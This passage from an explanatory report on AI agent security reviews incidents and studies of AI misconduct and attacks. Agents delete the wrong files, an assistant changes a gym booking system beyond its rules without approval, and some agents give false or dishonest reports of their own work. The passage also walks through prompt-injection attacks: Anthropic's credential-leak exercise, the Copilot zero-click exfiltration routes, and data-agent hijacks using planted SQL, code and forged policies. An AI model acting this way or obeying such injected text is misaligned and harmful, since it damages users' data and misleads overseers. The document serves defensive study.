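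This was direct prompt injection. The instructions came from Claude's user, who had not written them. Anthropic says its model-level defences rely on what the user wants, so when the user types an instruction, a classifier has nothing unusual to catch. It adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Nobody tested that comparison, and some contractors would surely have paused at a step that mailed out a password file.

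The 24-in-25 figure is for one prompt that the researcher had already used successfully, so it is not a general success rate for prompt injection. According to the same post, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only about 0.1% of the time on a standard benchmark. The exercise does show that a disguised request arriving through the user can succeed almost every time.

An employee trusted an email, the model carried out a harmful step among harmless ones, and no control outside the model blocked it. Anthropic concludes that only an external control could have been relied on, either a file boundary that kept the keys out of Claude's reach or an egress control that blocked the transmission regardless of the reason for it. Egress controls also need care, since in a separate case data left through a domain that Anthropic had approved.

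After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, which meant they might pick up the attack. The team added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that it would notice if one did.

### Microsoft Copilot and the unread email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a company's email, chats and files. This gives it access to a lot of private data, and anyone can add to what it reads by emailing an employee.

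On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways to exploit this, which the research arm of the network-security company Cato Networks had found. The attacks are "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to open the message or follow a link. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the steps. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieves the email as possibly relevant, and the instructions enter its context alongside the question. Copilot then gathers confidential data and sends it out by one of three routes.

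| How the data left | Component that let it out | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
| In the address of an image | The Bing service that fetched the image | 15 November |
| In a link inside a document that Copilot had created | Background software that processed the saved file | 11 November |
| Through Python code that Copilot ran | A sandbox that should have had no network access | 17 September |

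In all three cases, Microsoft's filter against injected instructions failed to stop the email. The third row is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to contain an agent with ordinary software, because a limit outside the model also failed. Microsoft rated that flaw critical. Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and the last patch came almost three months after the last report.

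The same researchers had disclosed a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in June 2025, when they worked at Aim Security, which Cato later bought. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The Next Web reports two one-click attacks found by another security company, Varonis. The first, Reprompt, targeted the personal version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. The second, SearchLeak, worked against the business version despite its additional guardrails. A third Varonis attack, CoSnitch, followed in August and used malicious links and false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

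Microsoft has patched each of these, presumably closing those particular routes. The run of cases supports Cato's view, reported by Faisal, that new routes keep appearing because Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and because each ability Microsoft added, such as writing files or running code, created another way for data to leak.

Some leaks begin with a bug in conventional code. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found one in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a click was real, so another extension could fake one. The bug was serious because the agent had access to the user's mail, but a programmer can fix it by adding the missing check.

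### A test of six data-analysis systems

A single demonstration cannot show how widespread a weakness is. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest controlled test of agents connected to databases. It studied "data agents", which answer an analyst's questions by writing SQL queries and Python programs, and covered four open-source systems (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones (Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent).

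The researchers assumed an attacker who could not alter the model, the software, the security policy or the database system. An outsider could only supply data that the company would load, and a malicious insider could only ask questions. In one of their examples, which resembles the support ticket, an analyst asks the agent to reconcile quarterly figures, but an outsider has written an instruction in one table cell to export the customer contact list as well.

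The researchers devised 14 techniques with three aims. A hijack makes the agent do or reveal something its policy forbids, a misleading attack makes it report a false figure, and a draining attack makes it waste computing time. For each technique, a language model wrote 25 attacks (five designs, each adapted to five databases), and the team finalized all 350 before running any. One of the commercial systems could not run every technique. Including a further comparison of language models, the team ran 3,075 tests.

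The table gives success rates for five techniques that rely on planted material. The first four columns all show results for DB-GPT, each with a different model.

| What the attacker planted | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL in a data field | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| Program code in a data field | 48% | 16% | 44% | 68% | 0% | Not tested |
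| A false claim about access rights | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| A false rule in a document | 12% | 12% | 8% | 52% | 80% | 84% |
| A forged policy document | 44% | 28% | 28% | 36% | 80% | 88% |

The first three rows are hijacks. Across all six hijacking techniques in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were each hijacked in 32 of 150 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 34 and DeepSeek V3.2 in 61. Choosing any of the first three models over DeepSeek roughly halved the number of successful attacks. Which attacks worked also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 resisted planted code much better than Claude did, while Claude was the only one of the four that was never fooled by a false claim about access rights.

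Databricks did far better, with one successful hijack in 150. When its agent refused, it often cited the policy it had to follow, and Wang and colleagues infer that policy instructions should stay in the context throughout a session. That is plausible, but the product's ordinary access controls were also on and outsiders could not see inside it, so nobody can tell from these tests how much the instructions and the access controls each contributed.

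The commercial systems do worst in the last two rows, where the attacker wants a wrong answer. In one illustration, a planted file contains an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. This contradicts the database's own description of the revenue column, but the agent reports the inflated total. The database itself remains correct. Read and write permissions would not have prevented this, because the agent was allowed to read both sources and had no rule for which to follow. The researchers gave BigQuery the false documents as plain text, so its figures reflect which sources it trusts but not how it extracts text from files.

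In another technique, a malicious insider plants no text but asks for the total tax paid across all regions, then for the total across all regions except the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals that person's tax. Each query is permissible on its own, so a check that examines queries one at a time approves both. Step-by-step attacks like this succeeded in 12% of attempts on BigQuery and in none on Databricks.

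How far a successful hijack spread depended heavily on the system around the model. DB-GPT ran its code inside a container, an environment sealed off from the rest of the host computer. With DeepSeek V3.2 as its model, about 41% of hijacks had some effect, but none got beyond the container. On each of the other three open-source systems, between 2.7% and 9.3% of hijacks reached the host computer, the network or files outside the permitted folder. Some of these hijacks could set up scheduled tasks to keep repeating the attacker's action.

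Each percentage in the table comes from 25 attacks, so one attack changes it by four points. The attacks were built to cover different designs, and their average is a poor guide to what a real attacker would achieve. The study counted a hijack as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply. DataInterpreter looked fairly safe, but it often failed to connect to the database. The Claude model in the test is older than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable, the models involved in the August file deletions. These limits least affect the finding that no system blocked every technique.

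### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

Every attack described here came from researchers or from a company testing itself. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial catalogue, classes HiddenLayer's deletion as an "exercise". News coverage can make such research look like a real attack. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a campaign to steal data from victims, but Cato's researchers developed it and reported the flaws to Microsoft months before publishing them.

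Most of these researchers also have something to sell. HiddenLayer, Eve Security, Cato, Varonis and Manifold are all security companies, and Martin ends by recommending HiddenLayer's own detection product. Their interest affects which cases they publish and which fixes they recommend, and the recommendations deserve more scepticism than the cases. Microsoft patched the flaws Cato reported, which confirms that they were real, but no other party has provided comparable confirmation of Eve Security's staged deletion. Anthropic had little commercial reason to announce that Claude gave away credentials in 24 of 25 runs, although its post also promotes the containment built into its products. Wang and colleagues have released full transcripts for the four open-source systems, so others can check those results.

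Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, and Cato says it knows of no exploitation of ReLeak. These statements cover only attacks that someone has detected, and a successful injection can leave little evidence. Anthropic points out that after a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

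## Is randomness the cause of these failures?

The developer who lost 48,218 files in September had already seen Claude Code finish ten tasks on the same project without trouble. The failure on the eleventh may have been chance, with the model happening to sample an unlikely token. But that task also differed from the earlier ones because it involved rebuilding a copy that contained links to the live files, and Claude might have deleted the same files on every attempt. No report mentions anyone running the task again from the same starting point, so it is unknown whether randomness caused the deletion.

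People who call language models "non-deterministic" may mean any of three properties. The shop's support agent could have any of them without the others.

- Run-to-run variation: the agent receives the same ticket twice, with the same instructions and the same data, and looks up the order once but escalates the case the other time.
- Sensitivity to wording: the agent treats "my parcel never came" differently from "my parcel has not arrived", even if it treats each sentence the same way every time.
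- Lack of a specification: nobody can work out from a document or from source code what the agent will do with a ticket it has not yet seen.

Only run-to-run variation is non-determinism in the strict sense. In ordinary software, the three can occur separately. Some sorting programs make random choices as they work but always return the same sorted list. A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a string of digits that changes completely if one letter changes, but the same text always produces the same string, and the function follows a published specification. Engineers don't worry about either program the way they worry about an agent with a database login.

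### Where the variation between runs comes from

The most familiar source of non-determinism is sampling, the random choice of each token. A developer who controls the whole system can repeat the choices by fixing the seed, the number from which the pseudo-random sequence starts.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but in practice the output still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model computes its scores from a huge number of these rounded sums.

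A model's answers to the same request can vary because the server processes customers' requests in shared batches of changing size. To save time, the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips, whose parallel processors can finish in an unpredictable order. That explanation does not fit Thinking Machines Lab's finding that the same multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same answer 1,000 times in a row.

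To measure the effect, the lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

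The lab then rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that each one adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" operations, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the operations and 42 with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS announced in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, could do the same. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts some extra computing time, but a customer of a hosted model depends on what the provider offers.

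Even a repeatable model can give different answers when the system around it changes. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memories, timeouts, retries and live databases among the things that can differ between two apparently identical runs. For example, if a parcel ships between two runs, an agent that looks up its status in a database should give two different replies, even with a fixed seed. To replay a failure faithfully, a developer has to save the full context and every tool result, then feed them back to the model in the same order.

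A changed environment can also cause a disaster without any randomness. Terraform deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform because the old state file listed it, exactly as Terraform's rules required.

### How consistently do agents use their tools?

A different adjective in a biography is harmless, so the number of distinct texts is a poor measure of risk. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared agents' actions instead. Six models, run at temperature 1.0, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks included finding an email, looking up the sender and scheduling a meeting. The agents' ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so differences between runs had to come from the models and the servers running them.

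The first measure, tool sequence similarity (TSS), looks only at which tools an agent called and in what order. For two runs with tool sequences s and t,

similarity = 1 − EditDistance(s, t) / max(|s|, |t|)

The edit distance is the number of calls one would have to insert, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other, and |s| is the number of calls in s. TSS is the average similarity over every pair of runs. If one run searches the email, looks up the sender and schedules the meeting, and another skips the look-up, the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

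The second measure, argument consistency (AC), looks at the inputs to the tools, which programmers call arguments. It lines up two runs step by step and treats each call as a set of names and values. If the two sets are F and G,

overlap = |F ∩ G| / |F ∪ G|

AC is the average overlap across every pair of runs and every step that both runs reached. Suppose one run searches for "Alice" with a limit of ten results and another searches for "alice" with the same limit. The searches share one of three distinct items, so their overlap is 0.33, although most search tools would return the same emails for both.

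Across all models and tasks, TSS averaged 0.87 and AC averaged 0.69. The agents mostly followed the same procedure each time but filled in the details differently. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

| Type of task | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finding data | 0.89 | 0.65 |
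| Computation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The ambiguous requests were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and their argument consistency was 28% lower than that of the other tasks. Yagubyan concludes that developers gain more consistency by writing clearer requests than by switching models. The evidence that clearer requests help is good. The evidence that they help more than switching models is weaker, because argument consistency also ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4o to 0.81 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the study was too small to tell whether that gap was real.

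When runs diverged, the first difference appeared in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could compare an agent's first two calls with those from a known good run.

The study also found that 77.1% of all runs were correct. Where agents used tools in a consistent order (a TSS of at least 0.90), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where the order was less consistent. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness (a correlation of 0.12), and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments "benign".

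That conclusion does not apply to an agent with a general database tool. Suppose the shop's agent answers a ticket with a SELECT query in one run and a DELETE in the next. Both runs consist of one call to `execute_sql` and differ only in the argument, so their tool sequence similarity is a perfect 1. AC would reflect the difference with a score of zero, but it would give the same score to two harmless SELECT queries that differ only in column order. Yagubyan's tools had narrower purposes, such as looking up a contact, which leaves less room for a dangerous argument.

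The scoring also partly creates the link between tool order and success. A run counted as correct only if the agent called every tool the task required, so skipping one lowered both the similarity and the score.

### Do newer models vary less?

Yagubyan's models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are all well over a year old. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One of its two benchmarks resembles the shop's support desk, because the agents issue refunds and change bookings in a database. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

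One measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The change in order is often harmless, but it matters a great deal if one action makes a backup and another deletes the original.

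*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent models and tests whether agents can find the faulty code behind 120 real bugs in large software systems. The researchers ran each agent three times per bug and called a bug "flaky" if the share of the faulty code that the agent found varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs. The share of flaky bugs was 12% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 19% for GPT-5.5, and it reached 30% for the least stable models. Results again varied more when requests were vague. For GPT-5.5, 29% of bugs were flaky when the bug report neither named the faulty code nor included a record of the crash, compared with 12% when the report named the exact function.

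One of these bugs shows how a small difference in an argument can decide the result. In every run, the agent opened the right log file early. In the successful runs, it searched the file for "Exception" and found the crucial error. In the failed runs, it searched for messages about a different process, or read particular lines, and built a plausible but wrong explanation. So varying arguments are not always benign, even in a task where the agent only reads. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether a wrong diagnosis leads to a destructive repair.

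### How much does wording matter?

Running a model repeatedly on the same text cannot show whether its results depend on wording, so Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each task in five ways that kept its meaning. Some models were much less accurate on the rewritten tasks, although nearly all handled tool timeouts and errors well. The newest models generally did slightly better.

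The measure may understate the problem because it divides an agent's overall accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals. If new wording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the measure shows no change, even though the agent behaved differently on 20 tasks.

The format of a model's input can affect its scores more than chance does. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models with ten different seeds. On tasks with several rounds of tool calls, changing the seed moved the scores by up to about 3%. Pasting the conversation so far into a single message, instead of the usual separate messages, lowered scores by about 6–8% on the three models they tried, although the information was the same. The comparison is a little unfair to the pasted version,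 because the models' makers design them for separate messages. Still, a developer could easily make such a change during routine maintenance without expecting it to affect what the agent does.

### Data losses that repeat

Unlike these studies, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) measured data loss, as part of a larger study of what determines the damage. It gave four small open models database tasks that contained hazards, with sampling switched on, and ran each case (one wording of one task, on one database system with one set of permissions) three times with different seeds. For each model, in 94–96% of cases, either all three runs permanently lost protected data or none did.

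That sounds like proof that chance hardly matters, but most runs lost nothing, and runs that lose nothing always agree. If each run loses data with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that three runs agree is

p³ + (1 − p)³

At a loss rate of 15%, this gives 62%, or about 75% for only two runs. The models' actual loss rates ranged from 1.9% to 12.0%, so the fair comparison differs by model.

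Gemma-4-12B lost data most often, in 12.0% of runs. At that rate, chance alone would make all three runs of a case agree 68% of the time, but they agreed at least 94% of the time. No more than about 6% of its cases can have had mixed outcomes, so well over half of its losses must have come from cases in which all three runs lost data. Granite-4.1-8B lost data in only 1.9% of runs, and at that rate chance alone produces about 94% agreement. Its few losses seem to have been mostly one-offs.

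Kaya and colleagues also recorded whether the agent tried to run any destructive statement, successfully or not, and this less prominent figure is better evidence of repetition. The models tried in roughly half of their runs, so three runs would all agree by chance only about a quarter of the time. They agreed in 81–91% of cases. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the count included deletions and updates that the task had asked for.

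The task affected the results more than the seed or the wording did. Three paraphrases of the same request produced nearly the same results. One task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out a backup copy, so an agent that followed the instruction literally would delete the backup on every run, whatever the seed. The models tested are far smaller than the ones involved in the deletions reported by Claude users, and nobody has published a similar repeat test of data loss with a leading commercial model.

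### Would a perfectly repeatable model be safe?

The shop could replace its model with one that always gives the same output for the same context, which a company can build using batch-invariant operations. Its engineers could then save the context from a failed run, reproduce the failure whenever they liked, change the instructions and check that the new version handles that ticket correctly. A test that passed today would pass tomorrow, as long as the model, the context and the tool results stayed the same.

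But a deterministic model would also repeat its mistakes. If it misreads a certain kind of ticket as a request to delete pending orders, it will delete them every time that ticket arrives. The 1,000 answers about Feynman would still have been identical if the birthplace had been wrong. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about reliability scores, warning that a consistent agent can still pursue goals its user never intended.

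Even with a deterministic agent, the shop would also still lack a specification. Its engineers would know what the agent does with the tickets they had tested, but a customer's next ticket will contain a new name, date and complaint, so the agent would rarely see exactly the same context twice. A reviewer also couldn't list every query the agent might send, as they could for the "Where is my order?" button. If a programmer made that button also show a randomly chosen greeting, it would no longer be deterministic, but it would be no more dangerous.

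An attacker could still steer the repeatable model, because it would still read tickets and instructions in one stream. Resending a failed text would no longer help, but the attacker could change a few words and try again, and any text that worked would work every time in the same context. If the shop used an open model, the attacker could also test attacks on a private copy, although they would have to guess the shop's instructions. Anthropic's credentials test was already close to this situation, with 24 leaks in 25 runs, and removing the remaining variation would probably have produced 25 leaks.

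### What randomness does add

Test results are weaker evidence when an agent behaves differently from run to run. The toy support agent described by Hydari and Iqbal denied a refund in about 2% of runs at a temperature of 1, so a developer who tried the same request ten times would see no denial about four times out of five. For an ordinary program with fixed inputs, one correct run would be enough. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that benchmarks run every task several times, and that companies require a minimum level of consistency before an agent moves from a trial to live use. They say the minimum should depend on who checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who reviews its output without being an acceptable replacement for that person.

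Variation also makes failures harder to investigate. An engineer who reruns the task that deleted a table may see the agent behave correctly, leaving no failure to study. Saved logs help because they at least preserve the sequence of calls.

Developers can make some use of variation by running a risky task several times on a copy of the database and asking a person to check whenever the results differ. This would catch the kind of one-off loss that seems to have occurred with Granite, but it would miss most of the losses with Gemma, because all three runs in those cases produced the same wrong outcome.

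Randomness also helps attackers, as Selvi (2024) shows in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, written for the security company NCC Group. Selvi tried to make a test application answer "Secure" against its instructions. The first attempt failed, and a tester used to SQL injection might have concluded that the application was protected, because a database responds to the same text in the same way each time. Selvi sent the same text several more times, and eventually it worked. The demonstration used a model from early 2024, and current models resist crude attacks much better, but as long as the output varies, a security test that tries each attack once can miss a real weakness.

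Selvi adds that an apparent success also needs checking, since a model may invent the "secret instructions" it seems to reveal. A low limit on the number of requests a service accepts makes the same testing take longer, and would also slow down an attacker who keeps retrying.

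## Does it follow that such systems will fail predictably?

Ten clean test runs are thin evidence about an agent that will go on to handle millions of tickets. Many engineers go further and argue that a company should expect serious failures wherever a language model holds powerful credentials. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every probabilistic defence sometimes misses. A probabilistic defence is a safeguard that works most of the time, such as training, a written instruction or a classifier.
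2. Companies run agents very often.
3. The agents' credentials permit serious harm.
4. Therefore companies should expect some serious failures.

### How far the premises hold

Anthropic accepts that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", but such a rate can still be too small to matter. If an agent made a serious mistake once in a trillion tasks, a shop with 20,000 tickets a day would wait about 137,000 years for one on average. The argument therefore holds only if the miss rate is high enough for the number of runs. Fixing the seed to make the model repeatable would not remove the misses, because the model would repeat them too.

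Few people dispute that companies run agents often, but the claim about credentials is true of only some agents. PocketOS's agent found a token that could delete disks, whereas a support agent that holds only the SELECT privilege on one table cannot delete anything, however often it runs. Access is growing, though. By the time of its May 2026 post, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

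The argument also holds only if nothing outside the model stops the mistake. A deterministic boundary, a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs, can stop it. A company can change the model's access and these boundaries more directly than anything else the argument depends on.

### Which failures can a company foresee?

The argument predicts kinds of failure, but it does not predict the ticket, the table or the day. Nobody could have forecast that Claude would follow 614 folder links in September. A developer could have foreseen that an agent with the right to delete files would one day delete the wrong ones. The incidents and tests so far suggest four kinds to plan for:

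- destruction of the wrong target, such as a live disk in place of a test one;
- disclosure, such as a password file sent to an outside address;
- use of authority that nobody meant to give;
- false reports of what the agent did.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case of unintended authority, first reported by ABC News on 10 August, in which a user wanted a place in a gym class. Without the user's approval, an AI assistant changed the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer, who had no connection with the assistant, from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

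False reports are dangerous because they can hide the other failures or delay the repair, as when Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Newer models make fewer of them. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's tests found that Claude Fable 5 summarized coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The test cases are not a sample of ordinary work, so users may see a different rate. Even at 4.6%, or about one summary in 22, a company can't rely on the agent's report that a database is intact.

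### How many failures, and how much loss?

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The average loss over the same runs is

expected loss = runs × failure rate × damage

where damage means the average cost of one failure.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 20,000 tasks a day and makes a serious mistake once in every 100,000 tasks. It would then make one serious mistake every five days on average. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured such a rate for a real support agent.

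| Period | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5 days | 1 | 63% |
| 30 days | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 year | 73 | Almost 100% |

The shop can be nearly sure of a failure within the month, but about one week in four would pass without one. A developer who gives the same agent 20 tasks a day would wait nearly 14 years on average for a failure. Among a thousand such developers, there would be a failure every five days on average, so most of them could truthfully call the agent reliable while reports of failures kept appearing.

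The average loss can also be misleading. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 failures cost the shop $100 to fix and one costs $1 million. The average failure then costs about $1,100, so 73 failures a year cost about $80,000 on average. But in roughly 93 years out of 100, the million-dollar failure would not happen and the shop would pay only about $7,300. Several cheap years in a row would therefore be poor evidence that the arrangement was safe.

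The shop could cut the expected loss to about $8,000 a year either by finding a model that fails a tenth as often or by restricting the agent's login so that the worst failure would cost $10,000. Engineers call the most damage an agent could do with its access the blast radius. Anthropic also divides deployment risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage keeps growing with the models' abilities and access.

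### Are repeated attempts independent?

The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that runs are independent. Prompt-injection tests can check this assumption because testers attack the same system many times. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the text after each failure. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate per attempt would give about a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100.

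Rounding could account for that gap. A reported 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15% before rounding. If attempts are independent, rates in that range would produce between 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 attempts, which includes the measured figure.

The answer is clearer in results for other models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The technology site VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for two later models. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

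| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. But in every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent, and rounding could explain the gap only for Opus 4.7. The most likely reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. An average success rate of 5% could mean that each attempt has a 5% chance of working against any target, so an attacker with 100 attempts would break into almost any of them. It could also mean that attempts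 always work against five targets in 100 and never work against the rest, so trying again gains nothing. Real systems seem to lie somewhere in between.

Accidents probably cluster too. The shop's agent might delete orders only when a ticket contains one unusual phrase. If a change to the website then put that phrase into every ticket for an hour, the shop could have its 73 failures in that hour and none for the rest of the year. The formula for the chance of at least one failure would overstate the risk in a typical month. The average of 73 a year would still be right, because multiplying runs by the failure rate does not require independence. But a shop that has planned for one mistake every few days may cope badly with 73 at once.

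### Who treats the combination as a pattern?

Farber (2023), in *Protect Data Security When Deploying LLMs*, warned that varying responses make it extremely difficult to defend the data a model can reach. Farber was writing for Dig Security, which sold data-security software. *Securing LLM-Backed Systems* (2024), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, named two sources of difficulty, models' non-determinism and their lack of separate channels for commands and data.

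The alliance's position is closest to the argument above. Rempe (2025), in *LLMs Writing Code?*, summarises it as a warning that combining non-deterministic models with the right to execute code is a major security risk. Rempe advises developers to treat the model as an "untrusted advisor", to let ordinary software handle identity checks, permissions and execution, and to ask whether the company would give access to its live systems to an intern who had no context and whose code nobody reviewed.

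FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also names non-determinism as a risk in *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, but its concern is reliability. It warns that a bank might get different risk assessments or compliance checks from identical inputs, and that engineers may be unable to reproduce a fault. Its examples include contradictory answers to customers and faulty code, but not deleted databases.

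OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, focuses on what the model can do. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. The risk ranked sixth on the 2025 list and third in 2026. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, advised assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access and do (OWASP, 2026).

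David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), took a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy when it is an ordinary program, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no fix removes the risk. A designer should assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. For the online shop, this means treating anyone who can send a ticket as if they held the agent's database login. If the remaining risk is intolerable, David C concludes, the task may not suit a language model.

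Joint guidance released on 1 May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It says an agent may take different actions in response to identical prompts, partly because of random model behaviour. It lists this under accountability because the variation makes an action harder to reproduce and explain. The guidance advises organisations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

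These bodies agree more about the remedy than about the cause. The Cloud Security Alliance stresses non-determinism, the NCSC stresses the missing separation between instructions and data, and OWASP's definition applies whatever the cause. Their guidance therefore strongly supports limiting an agent's access, but gives much less support to the claim that randomness destroys data. The NCSC post and the joint guidance also both refer to OWASP's lists, so the bodies' agreement does not come from independent findings.

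### People and ordinary software also fail

The formulas apply equally to people. Human engineers also delete the wrong disk, as one of Railway's customers did. If the shop's staff made the same serious mistake once in 50,000 tasks, replacing them with the hypothetical agent would halve the number of accidents. Without a published comparison between real agents and the people they replace, the argument cannot establish that using an agent increases the risk.

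It can still support limits on access, because companies already limit what people can do for the same reason. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends giving each sub-task the least privilege it needs, as one would with "corruptible humans". The limits are more important for agents because copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to share a weakness, while the 500 people who might be needed to handle 20,000 tickets a day, at 40 each, would tend to make different mistakes. An agent can also act faster than a person can monitor it, as the joint guidance warns.

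Copies of ordinary software also share weaknesses, but programmers can fix many of them permanently, as they do for SQL injection with parameterised queries. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that better defaults followed a decade of breaches. David C does not expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection, and fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

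### Models keep improving

There is strong evidence that models are getting better at resisting attacks. According to Schneier on Security, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts on the same Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for the strongest GPT-5.6 variant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

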